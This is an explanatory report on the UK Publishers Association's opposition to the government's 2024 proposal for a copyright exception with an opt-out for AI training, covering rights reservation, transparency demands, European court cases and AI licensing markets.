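# The UK Publishers Association's response to the 2024 Copyright and AI consultation

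## What the government proposed and how the Association first reacted

The Publishers Association, the trade body for book, journal and electronic publishers in the United Kingdom, replied in February 2025 to a government consultation on copyright and artificial intelligence (AI). Ministers had proposed to let AI developers copy published works for training unless the rights holder objected. The Association opposed the plan. It wanted the government to keep requiring developers to get permission, make them disclose which works they use, and rely on paid licences for access.

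The Publishers Association (2025) represents over 150 UK publishers and puts the industry's contribution to the UK economy at £11 billion. Its members sell novels, textbooks, journal subscriptions and research databases. Most acquire the rights to these works from authors, and those rights are valuable because publishers can use them to legally stop others from copying. AI developers copy text on a very large scale because language models are trained to write using patterns in billions of examples. If developers are allowed to copy a publisher's catalogue without permission, they have less reason to pay for it, and the resulting models may compete with the books they were trained on.

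### The law before the consultation

Under section 17 of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, anyone who copies a protected work in the UK needs the rights holder's permission, unless a copyright exception allows that use without it. Copying includes storing a work in any medium, so a file on a server counts as a copy. The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies the points at which AI development involves copying. Someone gathers works into a dataset, and the developer then downloads it, cleans and reformats it, and may make further copies while the model trains. Each of these acts needs a licence or an exception if it takes place in the UK.

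The relevant exceptions concern text and data mining (TDM), the automated analysis of large amounts of text or data to find patterns. Copyright protects an author's expression but not facts, so a chemist may read a thousand articles and note down every melting point in them. A program doing the same usually has to copy the articles first, which requires permission unless an exception applies. Since 2014, section 29A of the Act has allowed this copying without permission, but only for non-commercial research by a person who already has lawful access to the material. It does not cover a company training a commercial model. Some developers have also cited section 28A, which allows temporary copies such as those in a browser's cache. The copy must be transient or incidental, form an essential part of a technological process, and have no independent economic significance.

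In the foreword to the Intellectual Property Office's consultation paper, *Copyright and AI* (2024), ministers called the application of copyright law to AI training "disputed". Publishers answered that the law was perfectly clear. Both had a point. It is clear, and the paper itself stated, that copying works to train a model requires a licence unless an exception applies. The doubt was about how far developers could stretch the existing exceptions and, more importantly, about where the copying took place. Copying is subject to the law of the country where it happens, and large AI firms told the government that they train their main models outside the UK, usually in the United States. There they rely on fair use, a flexible defence that American courts apply case by case.

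The government had already tried once to change the law. In June 2022 it announced a TDM exception for any purpose, including commercial use, with no opt-out for rights holders. The creative industries objected, and in February 2023 the minister George Freeman told the House of Commons that the plan would not go ahead. Ministers then hoped that the creative and AI industries would agree a voluntary code of practice. That also failed, as Anderson (2024) recalled in *The Publishers Association on the UK’s AI Consultation* when the next attempt began.

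### The consultation and its four options

Keir Starmer's Labour government opened the new consultation on 17 December 2024 and closed it on 25 February 2025. It contained 47 questions (Wilkins, 2025, *UK Government published consultation paper on copyright and artificial intelligence*). The first 29 concerned training models, and the rest dealt mostly with what models produce.

Ministers said they would judge any reform against three objectives:

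- control, so that rights holders can license the use of their works by AI models and seek payment for it
- access, so that developers can use large volumes of online content easily and lawfully
- transparency, so that the rules make sense to their users and developers reveal more about the works they train on

Giving rights holders control over their work conflicts with giving AI developers access to it, because a right to refuse matters only if it sometimes stops a developer from using the work. The four options differ mainly in how they resolve this conflict.

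- Option 0 would leave the law as it was. The Intellectual Property Office thought this would prolong the uncertainty for both sides.
- Option 1 would strengthen copyright so that AI training requires a licence in all cases, and firms serving the UK could not escape the rule by training abroad. The Office expected AI investment to go elsewhere and some of the most capable models to stay off the UK market. It also doubted that licensing would actually increase.
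- Option 2 would create a broad TDM exception with few or no restrictions, like Singapore's. The Office thought this "highly likely to constrain the growth of the creative and media sectors".
- Option 3, the government's preference, would create a TDM exception for any purpose, with an opt-out and transparency measures.

The paper based these judgements more on prediction than on evidence. The government asked respondents for figures on the economic effects and conceded that nobody knew how far the European Union's similar exception, in Article 4 of a 2019 copyright directive, had led to new licences.

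### How Option 3 would have worked

Under Option 3, a developer could copy works to mine them for any purpose, including training a commercial model. The permission would cover only this copying. A firm would still need a licence to pass the works on to the public or to have its model reproduce a substantial part of a book in its answers.

The developer would also need lawful access to the work. The Office counted works on the open internet and works available under a contract, such as a subscription, as lawfully accessible. A journal publisher could therefore charge more for subscriptions to account for mining. A publisher whose text is free to read online has no subscription price to raise, so the opt-out would be its main protection.

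The opt-out, or rights reservation, is an express statement by the rights holder that nobody may mine the work under the exception. For works online, it would have to be machine-readable. A website owner could use robots.txt, a small file that lists the pages crawlers should avoid. Other methods attach a notice to the individual file or enter the work in a central registry. If any rights holder in a work had reserved it in an accepted format, the exception would not apply, and a developer who copied the work anyway would infringe copyright. The Office acknowledged that a publisher or other licensee would often make this choice, and that the author's say would depend on the contract between them.

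Much of the design remained open, including whether a reservation of rights would cover copies of the same work on other websites. For example, a publisher might reserve its rights in a sample chapter on its own website while a bookshop's site carried the same chapter without a reservation. The Office thought it might be desirable for the reservation to cover the bookshop's copy too, which would require developers to look for other versions of a reserved text. It asked respondents what developers should do in such cases.

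The disclosure rules were equally unsettled. Developers would have to provide input transparency, meaning information about the works and sources behind their systems, but the Office only listed possible requirements. Developers might have to name specific works and datasets, identify the owners and purposes of their web crawlers, keep records, answer requests, or show that they had complied with reservations. The Office also accepted that trade secrets, commercial contracts and the burden on small firms could justify limits. The level of detail matters because a publisher could learn from a list of datasets that a developer had used a certain archive of web pages, but still not know whether a particular book was in it.

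The government expected owners of valuable works to reserve them and sell licences, while developers would use the remaining material, "usually lower value", without paying. This depends on how many owners manage to opt out. If few do, Option 3 comes close to Option 2. If nearly all do, developers are not much better off than under existing law. The government described both outcomes in its 2026 report but could not forecast which was more likely.

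Ministers made the proposed exception conditional on standards for reserving rights and for transparency, and the Intellectual Property Office wrote that "we would not introduce an exception without them". The measures could come into operation once "effective, proportionate, and accessible" technology was in place for rights holders and developers of all sizes. This was a real safeguard but a loose one, because the Office set no level of adoption or compliance that a system would have to reach to count as effective.

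### From "best effort" to "heist"

The Association's first response was courteous. In its statement on the day the consultation opened, *AI consultation ‘generationally important moment for the creative industries’*, Conway welcomed the exercise, promised to engage constructively, and called the preferred package "a genuine best effort by Ministers" at a compromise between technology firms and the creative industries. He also raised three objections that the Association maintained to the end: the measures were "entirely untested and unevidenced", nobody had made an objective case for a new exception, and no country had a watertight process for reserving rights. "Untested" was a little strong, given that the EU had a comparable exception in force. But the consultation paper partly supported his point about reserving rights, describing the EU's machine-readable opt-out as inconsistent in its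 practical application.

The Association's tone hardened four weeks later. On 13 January 2025 the government published the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a set of proposals for speeding up the development and use of AI that it had commissioned from the entrepreneur Matt Clifford. Clifford recommended reforming the UK's TDM rules while the consultation on that question still had six weeks to run. Conway replied for the Publishers Association the same day, saying that the UK could seize the growth AI offered "without facilitating a US tech-led heist of UK copyrighted works". He wanted assurances that the recommendation was not a fait accompli, and he wanted ministers to keep considering the alternative of enforcing the existing copyright regime and adding transparency provisions.

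When the consultation closed, Conway said in a Publishers Association statement that "the great copyright heist cannot go unchallenged." He argued that technology companies should pay for the content they "hoover up" just as they pay for electricity, and that the government urgently needed to regulate for transparency. He also pointed to the Booker, Grammy, Oscar and Nobel prize winners who had joined the campaign.

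The meaning of "heist" had also changed, from a warning in January about what a change in the law might permit to a description in February of something already under way. In *Government consultation into AI and Copyright closes today*, a partner article on the website PoliticsHome, Conway wrote that developers had been scraping copyrighted material on a huge scale without permission or payment, and that most rights holders could not tell whether their own works had been taken. This was a fair description of unlicensed copying, and the government had made much the same point in milder words in its own paper. But calling the copying theft assumed the answer to a legal question that courts in several countries were still considering, especially for copying done in the United States.

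The Association's policy changed much less than its rhetoric. In the same article, Conway insisted that AI "is not the enemy" and said publishers already used it in their own products. He called the opt-out "a huge leap of faith" and asked for a transparency law, followed by more licensing.

### What the submission contained

The government received 11,520 responses. Conway told his readers that the Association's response would be available on its website after the deadline. His article outlines that response, and two other documents report parts of it.

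Penguin Random House UK, a member of the Association, sent its own reply on the closing day. Its chief executive, Tom Weldon, wrote that the company had contributed to the Association's "detailed submission" and endorsed it, and he listed the core principles. He said that copyright law is clear and that the growing trade in AI licences shows there is no market failure for an exception to correct. He argued that transparency measures with real enforcement would lead to more deals, and that rights holders should decide when, how and where others use their work. He wrote that the opt-out "doesn't currently work technically or practically", but was reassured by the government's promise not to act without a workable one. He rejected Option 2 and supported removing copyright from computer-generated works with no human author.

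In its 2026 report, the UK government placed the Association among the supporters of Option 1, but found that most of the creative bodies in this group wanted the existing law to stay broadly as it was, with added transparency duties, and that few asked for tighter exceptions. According to the report, the Association cited an estimate that AI developers spend only 0.1 per cent of their budgets on licensing. It also expected UK academic publishers' income from commercial TDM licences to have grown substantially from the £335 million it had reported for 2021.

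These accounts are all selective. Officials chose passages that suited a thematic report, Conway was writing to win over politicians, and Weldon's phrasing may be his own. But the accounts agree on the main demands, so none of them is likely to misstate the Association's position.

The government quoted the Association's argument that if a developer trains a model abroad on content that UK copyright protects, "it follows that making that model available in the UK amounts to copyright infringement". The High Court later took a narrower view in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, decided in November 2025. It held that a model trained abroad can in principle be an infringing copy, but only if it contains or reproduces a copy of a protected work. The judge found no evidence that the image generator Stable Diffusion did. The case was under appeal when the government reported in March 2026. Under this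 ruling, a publisher would have to show that its text is still in the model. The Association's submission had offered some evidence of this kind, citing a model that reproduced passages from a Harry Potter novel word for word.

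## Why the Association said an opt-out would not work

The Association objected to Option 3 because it believed that developers should ask before they copy a book, and that publishers had no dependable way of telling them not to. Better software might solve the second problem, but Option 3 would still not require developers to ask first.

### Permission asked or assumed

Under existing law, a publisher's silence does not count as permission, but Option 3 would have let developers copy its books unless it opted out. In his letter for Penguin Random House UK, Weldon argued that the rights holder's power to decide "holds good and does not need to be reversed". UK Music, which represents the music industry, told the government that consent must be "obtained, never assumed". *‘Unsustainable status quo’* (Maher, 2025) reports that one response compared the plan to allowing burglars into any house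 without a sign on the front door forbidding them.

The burglar comparison overlooks that copyright law already allows some uses without permission. UK exceptions cover quotation, news reporting, teaching and libraries, and the Association was not trying to abolish them. Its principle must therefore be the narrower one that a company should ask before copying whole works in bulk to build a commercial product that may compete with them. That position is reasonable, but it is a judgement about fairness, so evidence about how well opt-outs work could not settle it.

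The government's promise to wait for a workable opt-out had reassured Weldon, so he clearly objected on practical grounds as well as on principle. The practical objections can be tested against evidence.

### How a reservation can miss a copy

A robots.txt file covers only its own website, so it has no effect on copies of the text elsewhere. A notice embedded in a file applies to that file. The TDM Reservation Protocol, for example, is an industry specification for declaring whether others may mine a web page, an image or an EPUB ebook.

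The difference matters because copies of a book end up in many places. For example, a publisher might release a novel and post the opening chapters on its own website, with a robots.txt file that disallows AI crawlers, but other copies would soon exist elsewhere.

- An online bookshop offers the same chapters as a free sample. Only the bookshop can edit its robots.txt file, and it may welcome crawlers because they help customers to find its pages.
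- A newspaper runs an extract under licence. Its website has its own rules on crawlers, which the publisher did not write.
- Someone removes the protection from the ebook and adds the full text to a pirate dataset. Books3 was a real dataset of this kind. It became part of a larger training collection called the Pile before its hosts took it down.

The publisher could also embed a reservation in the ebook so that it travels with the file, but platforms often strip such data when users upload files. The Association of Photographers, whose members have long had this problem with images, told the government that embedded data "is not robust, cannot be locked, and is editable at a later date".

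The law could help by making one reservation cover every copy. The government had not decided whether it should, but many rights holders wanted it to. The Alliance for IP, a coalition of rights holders' bodies, said a reservation should apply regardless of when, where and how anyone might copy the work. The novel's reservation would then cover the bookshop's sample, but a developer would have to recognise that sample among billions of other pages. Many developers wanted a reservation to count only if a crawler could read it at the point of collection. That rule would be much easier to follow, but the publisher would have to chase the bookshop and the newspaper.

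A central registry might divide this work more sensibly, since the publisher would record its refusal once and developers would look it up. It could also help developers find reserved books in datasets they already hold. But someone would have to build and run it, and developers would have to use it. The European Commission had only just begun a feasibility study when the UK consultation was open. An academic submission, *Response to the Intellectual Property Office consultation on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), reported finding no proven technical solution "anywhere in the world". This supports the Association's claim that no country had a watertight process.

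The Association's "watertight" standard was stricter than the government's, which a system could meet while still missing some copies. Existing copyright law does not prevent all unauthorised copying either, as the Books3 dataset of pirated books shows.

The bookshop's sample is a stronger argument against Option 3 than the pirated novel. The proposed exception required lawful access, so copying the novel from a pirate dataset in the UK would have stayed illegal. But if the publisher's rights reservation did not reach the bookshop, Option 3 would have let a company copy the sample lawfully without paying.

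### Late refusals, shared rights and disobedient crawlers

Many books were online long before anyone thought of reserving them from AI training. If a developer copied a novel in 2022 and the publisher reserved it in 2025, the reservation would come too late for any model already trained on it. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, called weights, slightly in response to each text, so the developer cannot simply find the novel in the finished model and delete it.

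A rule could still require the developer to leave the novel out of its next model. OpenAI objected to this, telling the government that it would have to recheck its data before every training run, in "a cycle of verification, removal, and retraining". OpenAI and other developers wanted to honour only the reservations in place when they acquired the data. This would be simpler for them, but publishers could not withdraw works that developers had already collected.

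Shared ownership causes another problem. An illustrated novel in translation may involve an author, a translator and an artist, who may disagree about AI. A reservation by any one of them would have been enough to opt the book out. But if the artist reserved the drawings only in a registry, a developer that checked just the publisher's website would miss the reservation. Some respondents warned that the status of such works would be unclear. Others pointed to films and sound recordings, which combine even more rights.

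Finally, a crawler can ignore the signal, because following robots.txt is voluntary and the file does not block access. The News Media Association, which represents news publishers, said some AI developers disguised their crawlers as human readers, switched between internet addresses and got past tests designed to keep out bots. Website owners can also block crawlers, and in July 2025 the internet services company Cloudflare launched a service that blocks AI crawlers by default from the websites it hosts. Blocking works better than a request, but it protects only the websites that use it.

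Penguin similarly said in its letter that developers continued to scrape content on a large scale, "including from pirate sites". This is a serious complaint about enforcement, but it applies to every option in the consultation, because a developer willing to ignore an opt-out may also ignore a requirement to obtain a licence. The particular danger of Option 3 was that honest developers could lawfully take works whose owners had tried to refuse or had not known that they needed to.

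### What happened in the European Union

The EU adopted its opt-out exception in Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive, well before ChatGPT existed. Weldon wrote that it was "designed for content extraction not content creation" and had proved unworkable for AI. The distinction has some force, since a program that mines articles for melting points produces a table of facts, while a language model can produce more articles. The British Copyright Council's *BCC Copyright and AI Submission* added that the opt-out created unnecessary ambiguity and complexity for both AI providers and rights holders.

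Courts have given the argument about extraction less support. In *Kneschke v LAION*, a German photographer sued LAION, a non-profit association that had built a dataset of nearly six billion pairs of images and descriptions. He had put his photograph online through a picture agency, whose website prohibited automated access. According to Unternehmen-Heute's *Datensatz für KI-Training*, LAION downloaded the photograph in 2021 to check that it matched its description. It then added the web address and description to the dataset, but not the photograph. The Hamburg appeal court ruled in December 2025 that a TDM exception covered the download.

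A refusal can fail, as it did for the photographer. LAION's software downloaded the picture despite the agency's published prohibition, and the photographer lost in court. But the case was not a clear test of a commercial opt-out, because LAION provides its data free for research and rights holders cannot opt out of the EU's separate exception for scientific research. The UK government also read the Hamburg rulings as support for applying the opt-out exception to building datasets, provided the works were lawfully accessible and rights holders had not opted out.

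Germany's Federal Court of Justice heard the photographer's further appeal on 3 September 2026. The presiding judge confirmed that the download was a copy, so the remaining question was whether an exception justified it. The photographer's lawyer said that comparing one picture with one caption was not data mining, while LAION's lawyer called it a textbook example. The court may refer questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union before it decides. Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026) gives 17 December 2026 as the date for the court's decision.

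The EU court is already considering a generative AI case that the Hungarian web publisher Like Company brought against Google. On 3 November 2026 Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General, advised the judges that the TDM exception generally allows the use of protected works to train language models. This is a strong answer to Weldon's distinction. Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, considered the exception's wording, context and purpose. He also found that his reading was not changed by the three-step test, the treaty rule that exceptions must be special cases that neither conflict with normal exploitation of a work nor unreasonably harm its owner. Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, notes that publishers can still opt out.

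The judges have yet to rule, and they may never decide the training questions. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press summary of the opinion, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), Szpunar advised them to declare those questions inadmissible. One of his reasons was the lack of evidence that Google had trained its Gemini models on Like Company's articles. UK publishers had similarly complained that they often could not tell whether a developer had used their works.

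Szpunar took a different view of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which an AI system finds outside documents, such as current articles, and uses them to answer a user. He thought it could infringe a press publisher's rights if the system got round an effective barrier such as a paywall, or if its answer reused the article's expression so closely that the user no longer needed the original. A Munich court also treated technical barriers as important in a 2026 case against the music generator Suno. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court found Suno had no lawful access to songs it took from YouTube by bypassing download restrictions.

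In *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, Schrepel (2026) criticises Szpunar for assuming that publishers can bargain with AI companies. He says no competition authority has found that they can. The objection matters for any opt-out because a publisher that refuses access may protect its books, but will earn a fee only if the developer wants them enough to pay.

Seven years after the directive, the EU has a working legal exception, but the technical rules are unfinished and there is still no settled way for every rights holder to opt out. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits the companies that sign it to obey robots.txt and to identify and follow reservations in metadata. The Commission has also consulted on which reservation methods developers should recognise. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets standards for the internet, is working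 on signals that would let a website accept search engines but refuse AI training. In March 2026 the UK government reported that the group still disagreed on important points, including how to treat retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

### Support for an opt-out, and the fear that it would work too well

Google supported a modified version of Option 3 and a separate exception for research. It said rights holders should have "choice and control" and argued that robots.txt already gave them this. Google said most of the website owners who had sent it feedback understood the file and could use it to achieve their goals. Meta also supported robots.txt as a familiar standard.

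This is good evidence that a newspaper can block a crawler from its own website. It is much weaker evidence that a novelist can block one from copies of a book on twenty websites that belong to other people. The Association was mostly asking about owners of works, whereas Google was discussing website owners.

Some support came from outside the large AI companies. Open Future, a European think tank, favoured the EU model. RELX, which publishes academic journals and sells analytical tools, thought Option 3 could bring rights holders and AI providers closer together "with the right safeguards". It recommended the TDM Reservation Protocol as a simple way to refuse mining and direct developers to a licence.

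Publishers did not all have the same interests. RELX could include the price of mining in its journal subscriptions, and because it made analytical tools, it had reasons to want access to other people's data. A publisher of novels has less control over where its text appears and may gain less from mining. But RELX's support depended on safeguards that did not yet exist, so its position was closer to the Association's than it might seem. The New Publishing Standard, a publishing blog critical of Conway, urged the industry to accept compromises and experiment with AI.

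Several developers of large models also opposed Option 3, but for the opposite reason from the Association. They expected opting out to become easy, and thought so many copyright owners would then do it that the exception would achieve little. These companies generally preferred Option 2, which had no opt-out.

The government set out both predictions as scenarios in its 2026 report. If owners reserved many works, developers training in the UK could not gather enough material under the exception and would still need licences, especially for the most valuable works. Publishers could keep selling access much as they do now. Large AI firms could fill the gaps from other sources, but startups would find this harder.

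If owners reserved few works, developers could assemble large datasets without paying. They would still buy books, journals and archives that were not publicly available, but anyone trying to license material from the open web would be "competing with free". The British Copyright Council also argued that the exception would in effect give developers free access to UK works. Small publishers and individual authors would suffer most, since they have the least time and technical help to reserve their works.

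The two predictions can both be right about different works. Many website owners will refuse, as Cloudflare's 2025 data suggests: robots.txt files completely banned AI crawlers more often than any other bots. News companies and large publishers would probably reserve a great deal, and authors with old books, scattered extracts and no technical staff much less. Option 3 might therefore have preserved licensing for large rights holders while weakening it for small ones, which an overall count of reserved works would not show.

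A UK exception would make no direct difference to models that developers train abroad, which limits both scenarios. The Startup Coalition, which represents technology startups, argued that companies would train on UK data whether or not its owners opted out, and that Britain would miss the economic benefit. The effects would be greater for smaller British firms that adapt existing models or use RAG, because they are more likely to make their copies in the UK.

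### An independent analysis with a different answer

CREATe, a publicly funded research centre on copyright at the University of Glasgow, agreed with the Association about the opt-out. In *Copyright and AI: Response by the CREATe Centre to the UK Government’s Consultation*, Kretschmer, Meletti, Bently and colleagues (2025) found that an opt-out would be difficult to implement, raise costs and make it harder for new companies to enter the market, and they wanted to keep permission as the default. Because CREATe had no catalogue to protect, its finding carries more weight than the same finding from a trade body.

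CREATe's recommendations were much less favourable to publishers. It proposed widening the existing exception for non-commercial research to cover all research before a product reaches the market. The current exception makes it difficult for universities to share datasets with one another, let alone with companies. Under the proposal, a company could copy books without permission while developing a model, but would have to disclose its sources and obtain licences before selling the product. A publisher could charge for a licence at that stage but could not refuse the initial copying.

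CREATe also wanted authors, artists and performers to have a legal right to a share of the money publishers and producers receive from AI licences. It had found that creators' earnings had fallen sharply over the previous decade and that AI deals did not lead transparently to royalties. *Copyright and AI in the UK*, a revised version of the analysis, called the government's approach a missed opportunity for a simpler innovation policy. CREATe's work supports the Association's case against opt-outs but challenges the assumption that protecting publishers' control also ensures authors get paid.

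## The alternative of a transparency law and paid licences

The Association wanted developers to pay for books through ordinary licences, and it thought a transparency law would get more of them to do so. Conway outlined the plan in his PoliticsHome article. It has four steps, counting his calls to enforce existing copyright law.

1. A new law requires developers to keep records of the content they use and disclose them to rights holders.
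2. Publishers use the records to find out which of their books a developer has copied.
3. The two sides negotiate a licence, which pays the publisher and gives the developer legal certainty.
4. If a developer refuses to pay, the publisher can sue under existing copyright law.

Only the first step needs new legislation. This helps explain how the Association could back Option 1, the government's option for strengthening copyright, while asking for little change to copyright law itself. Option 0 included no duty to disclose, and Option 1 was also meant to close the biggest gap in the Association's plan, training abroad.

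### What developers would have to disclose

The Publishers Association had called for "full transparency of input sources" before the 2024 consultation, in its *White paper on AI regulation PA consultation response* (2023). The Copyright Licensing Agency, a non-profit body that sells licences to copy from books, journals and magazines, said in its *AI and copyright consultation response* (2025) that disclosure should also cover works developers had copied in the past. It wanted rights holders to be able to license that use retrospectively.

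Most writers do not know whether they have a claim. Publishers Weekly's *U.K. Authors Weigh In on AI Licensing in New Survey* reports that 77 per cent of 13,574 members of the Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society (ALCS), which collects fees for writers, could not say whether developers had trained AI on their work. An author can try to make a model reproduce a passage, but this takes time and does not always work, as Ed Newton-Rex explained in the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2025) of 2 December. Newton-Rex, formerly of Stability AI, runs Fairly Trained, a non-profit that campaigns for creators' rights.

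According to the news service Knowledgespeak, 92 per cent of MPs in a survey that the Association commissioned thought AI developers should tell authors and publishers what they had trained on. The MPs might have disagreed more about how much detail to require.

A developer that has copied a novel's opening chapters from a bookshop's website could disclose the name of the website, the address of each page it copied, or the title of each book. The publisher would learn very little from the website's name, but could use the page addresses to find the sample chapters. A list of titles would be the most convenient for the publisher but the most expensive to produce, because there is no complete register of copyright works to check billions of pages against.

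Technology companies' representatives objected even to listing web page addresses. In the Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2025) of 9 December, Matthew Sinclair of the Computer and Communications Industry Association, whose members include many of the largest AI developers, said this would be "the largest regulatory disclosure in history". He also warned that detailed lists would show attackers how to poison a model by tampering with its sources. Vinous Ali of the Startup Coalition said small firms could not afford to store the data and make it searchable. Antony Walker of the trade body techUK thought a company asked to reveal trade secrets in the UK would train its models in the United States instead.

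Newton-Rex had addressed the cost a week earlier. He said developers already record where they get their data, because they will want it again for the next model. He proposed that they disclose enough for an outsider to rebuild the dataset, including the bulk collections they used, their filtering rules, and the web addresses and dates. OpenAI was once fairly open about its sources. It named the collection of 7,087 books behind its first GPT model and listed the main websites behind the second. Newton-Rex thought developers were afraid of lawsuits. He did not believe they were protecting trade secrets, since they mostly use the same sources.

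He makes a good case that handing over web addresses would be cheap. But his examples are tiny by current standards, and a small publisher could do little with a list of billions of addresses unless someone built a tool to search it. It would also matter who could see the list. Reema Selhi of DACS, a society that licenses visual artists' work, told the same hearing that developers could share their records in confidence when negotiating a licence. That would largely resolve the worry about trade secrets, but Newton-Rex objected that individual authors would never see the records and so could not defend their rights.

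Walker also questioned whether licensing depended on disclosure, since companies in the United States had signed large deals without a disclosure law. This is a fair point about publishers whose catalogues developers already want, but it applies less to a small press that does not know which developer to approach.

### Whether the licensing market already works

Penguin's Tom Weldon had argued that the growing trade in AI licences showed there was no market failure for an exception to correct. In March 2026, about two weeks before the government was due to report, the Association published a study to support this claim. According to UKSG's summary, *Content Superpower* (2026), named after the study, publishers had licensed works for text and data mining for a decade and had signed AI training deals by 2023. Licences for retrieval-augmented generation were now a meaningful and growing part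 of the market. The study forecast that the number of publishers active in AI licensing would almost double during 2026. Research Information's *Publishers call for AI transparency and copyright protection* adds that, according to the study's forecast, all the major academic publishers in the UK would be active by the end of the year.

The Association used the launch to ask ministers to rule out any copyright exception for AI, so it had an interest in showing a healthy market. The main findings give the number of publishers and the types of licence, but not prices, the total value of the deals or the authors' share. A publisher can count as "active" with one small deal, and the figure for academic publishers was a forecast. In a report later that month, the UK government agreed that the market was growing but said that limited public information made the effect of licensing deals hard to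 assess.

Other evidence confirms that developers buy licences. *AI licensing strategy for UK publishers* (Woods, 2026), written for the PPA, which represents magazine and business publishers, drew on 73 publicly known agreements. Newton-Rex told the Communications and Digital Committee that HarperCollins had licensed books to AI companies for $5,000 each. At that price, the nearly 200,000 pirated books in Books3 would have cost almost $1 billion to license.

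A very large AI company could pay that, but Ali told the Communications and Digital Committee that British start-ups had no chance of matching the sums in the deals she had seen. She wanted a TDM exception for commercial use. Newton-Rex's evidence suggests that publishers could instead charge a share of revenue. While he was at Stability AI, the company licensed 800,000 songs that way. Under such a deal, a start-up could pay as it earned money, if publishers were willing to take the risk.

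Selhi distinguished between deals for content, such as high-quality images with good descriptions, and licences for the copyright itself. A developer that pays for a journal archive gets clean files that it cannot find on the open web. It would have had to pay for them under Option 3 too, because the exception required lawful access. The success of academic publishers is therefore weak evidence that developers will pay for permission to copy text they can already reach. Selhi said no AI company had been interested in paying for DACS's collection of around 200,000 images, probably because they could get the images elsewhere for free.

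Sinclair used much the same distinction to argue for an exception. He said that companies license distinctive material that is not publicly available. A single web page, he said, is worth practically nothing to them, and they could not negotiate with the owner of every page. This is a market failure, because arranging the licence would cost more than the page is worth. But it does not apply to a novel with a known publisher and a price. Weldon's claim is therefore convincing for books and journals but not for the web as a whole.

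The Association estimates that developers spend only 0.1 per cent of their budgets on licensing, which fits poorly with its account of a thriving market. The figure suggests that developers could afford to pay much more, but also that they get most of their material without paying. The strength of this evidence depends on which developers the estimate covers and whether their budgets include chips and data centres. If spending is low because developers copy without licences, as publishers believe, an exception would make that copying legal without getting anyone paid.

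Uncertainty about the law may also have held back licence sales. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *Copyright owners v AI developers* (2026) takes this view. Selhi said that when DACS approached companies that make image generators, many said they would wait for the outcome of the government's consultation. She had also heard that licensing picked up in Australia after its government ruled out a TDM exception, though she called this evidence anecdotal.

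Walker thought an exception with an opt-out would encourage deals instead, by bringing more training to the UK and giving rights holders a clear way to refuse. He noted that most of the large deals so far had been in the United States, where developers rely on fair use. This seriously challenges the claim that licensing cannot survive alongside a permissive law. But American courts are still deciding how far fair use extends, and Newton-Rex believed that some companies bought licences because they feared a lawsuit, having seen the most demand in music, where record labels are known for suing. A secure exception would remove that fear, so the American deals do not show whether companies would still buy licences under one.

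### Licences for publishers too small to negotiate

Serena Dederding, the Copyright Licensing Agency's general counsel, told the Communications and Digital Committee that the market was "in its early stages" and that direct deals tended to be between large developers and large publishers or media companies. A small press may have no one who can negotiate an AI contract, and a developer has little reason to spend weeks on a deal for thirty books. With a collective licence, the developer signs one contract for works from many publishers, who share the fee.

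In April 2025, Publishers' Licensing Services (PLS) and the Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society (ALCS), which represent publishers and authors, agreed that the Copyright Licensing Agency (CLA) should develop a collective licence for generative AI. According to ALPSP's *PLS and ALCS agree to development of pioneering CLA generative AI licence* (2025), it would cover training, fine-tuning (further training to adapt an existing model) and retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), and would be open to rights holders who could not negotiate their own deals. The bodies expected to launch it in the third quarter of 2025, according to downthetubes' *Publishers Licensing Services Authors Licensing and Collecting Society partner with Copyright Licensing*.

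They missed that date. PLS launched the scheme on 10 March 2026, and Compare the Cloud's *Publishers launch collective AI licensing scheme* describes this as a first phase, in which publishers could opt in. Tobitt's (2026) *New AI licensing scheme to help smaller publishers strike deals with platforms* reported that publishers of any size could join, and that PLS planned an online store where AI companies would pay a fee to use the works. Publishers could still make their own deals.

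PLS was still signing up sellers at that stage, and developers could not yet buy the licence. After the government published its report later in March, the law firm Proskauer wrote that no collective licence for AI training was operating. The firm also said it was unclear whether the schemes would cover enough material or whether developers would accept the price.

Dederding said the Agency had found particular interest among businesses that wanted to train small language models and were anxious to comply with copyright law. These businesses could become a useful source of income, though they may not be the companies that publishers complain about most. A company that already copies books without permission has little reason to buy a collective licence, or any other kind, unless it expects publishers to enforce their rights.

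Under the scheme, the Agency passes licence fees to authors through their own society, so they do not have to rely on their publishers to share the money, as they do with direct deals. About 81 per cent of the writers in the ALCS survey said they would welcome a collective licence. Illustrators are in a worse position because DACS and PICSEL, the two artists' societies that belong to the Agency, have not joined the AI licence. The societies cannot tell whether a developer took a picture from a book or from somewhere else, and Selhi said they needed disclosure before they could take part.

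### Models trained abroad

The Association argues that offering a foreign-trained model in the UK infringes copyright. The High Court has already tested this argument once, in a case that the photograph licensing company Getty Images brought against Stability AI.

Getty had also accused Stability of copying its photographs in the UK, but it could not prove that the training had happened there and dropped the claim. In *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, the High Court judge, Joanna Smith, ordered wording to show that Getty had abandoned the claim, so that nobody could later suggest that the court had ruled on it. The case therefore did not decide whether a developer may train on protected works inside the UK without a licence.

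Getty was left with a claim of secondary infringement, which can apply to someone who imports or distributes an infringing copy. Getty argued that Stability's image generator, Stable Diffusion, was an infringing copy because making its weights in the UK would have infringed Getty's copyright (Adde, *Getty Images v Stability AI*, 2026). The judge disagreed, holding that using infringing copies to make something does not turn the result into an infringing copy (Sidley, *UK First Copyright vs AI Decision*, 2025).

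Publishers may have a better chance with a model that contains their text. According to Burges Salmon's *Getty Images v Stability AI*, Getty did not claim that Stable Diffusion stored copies of its photographs. The Association's Harry Potter evidence suggests that a model's weights did contain at least some of the novel's text. But Harry Potter is an easy case because people quote it all over the internet. The same test might find nothing from a little-known textbook, even if the developer had copied all of it.

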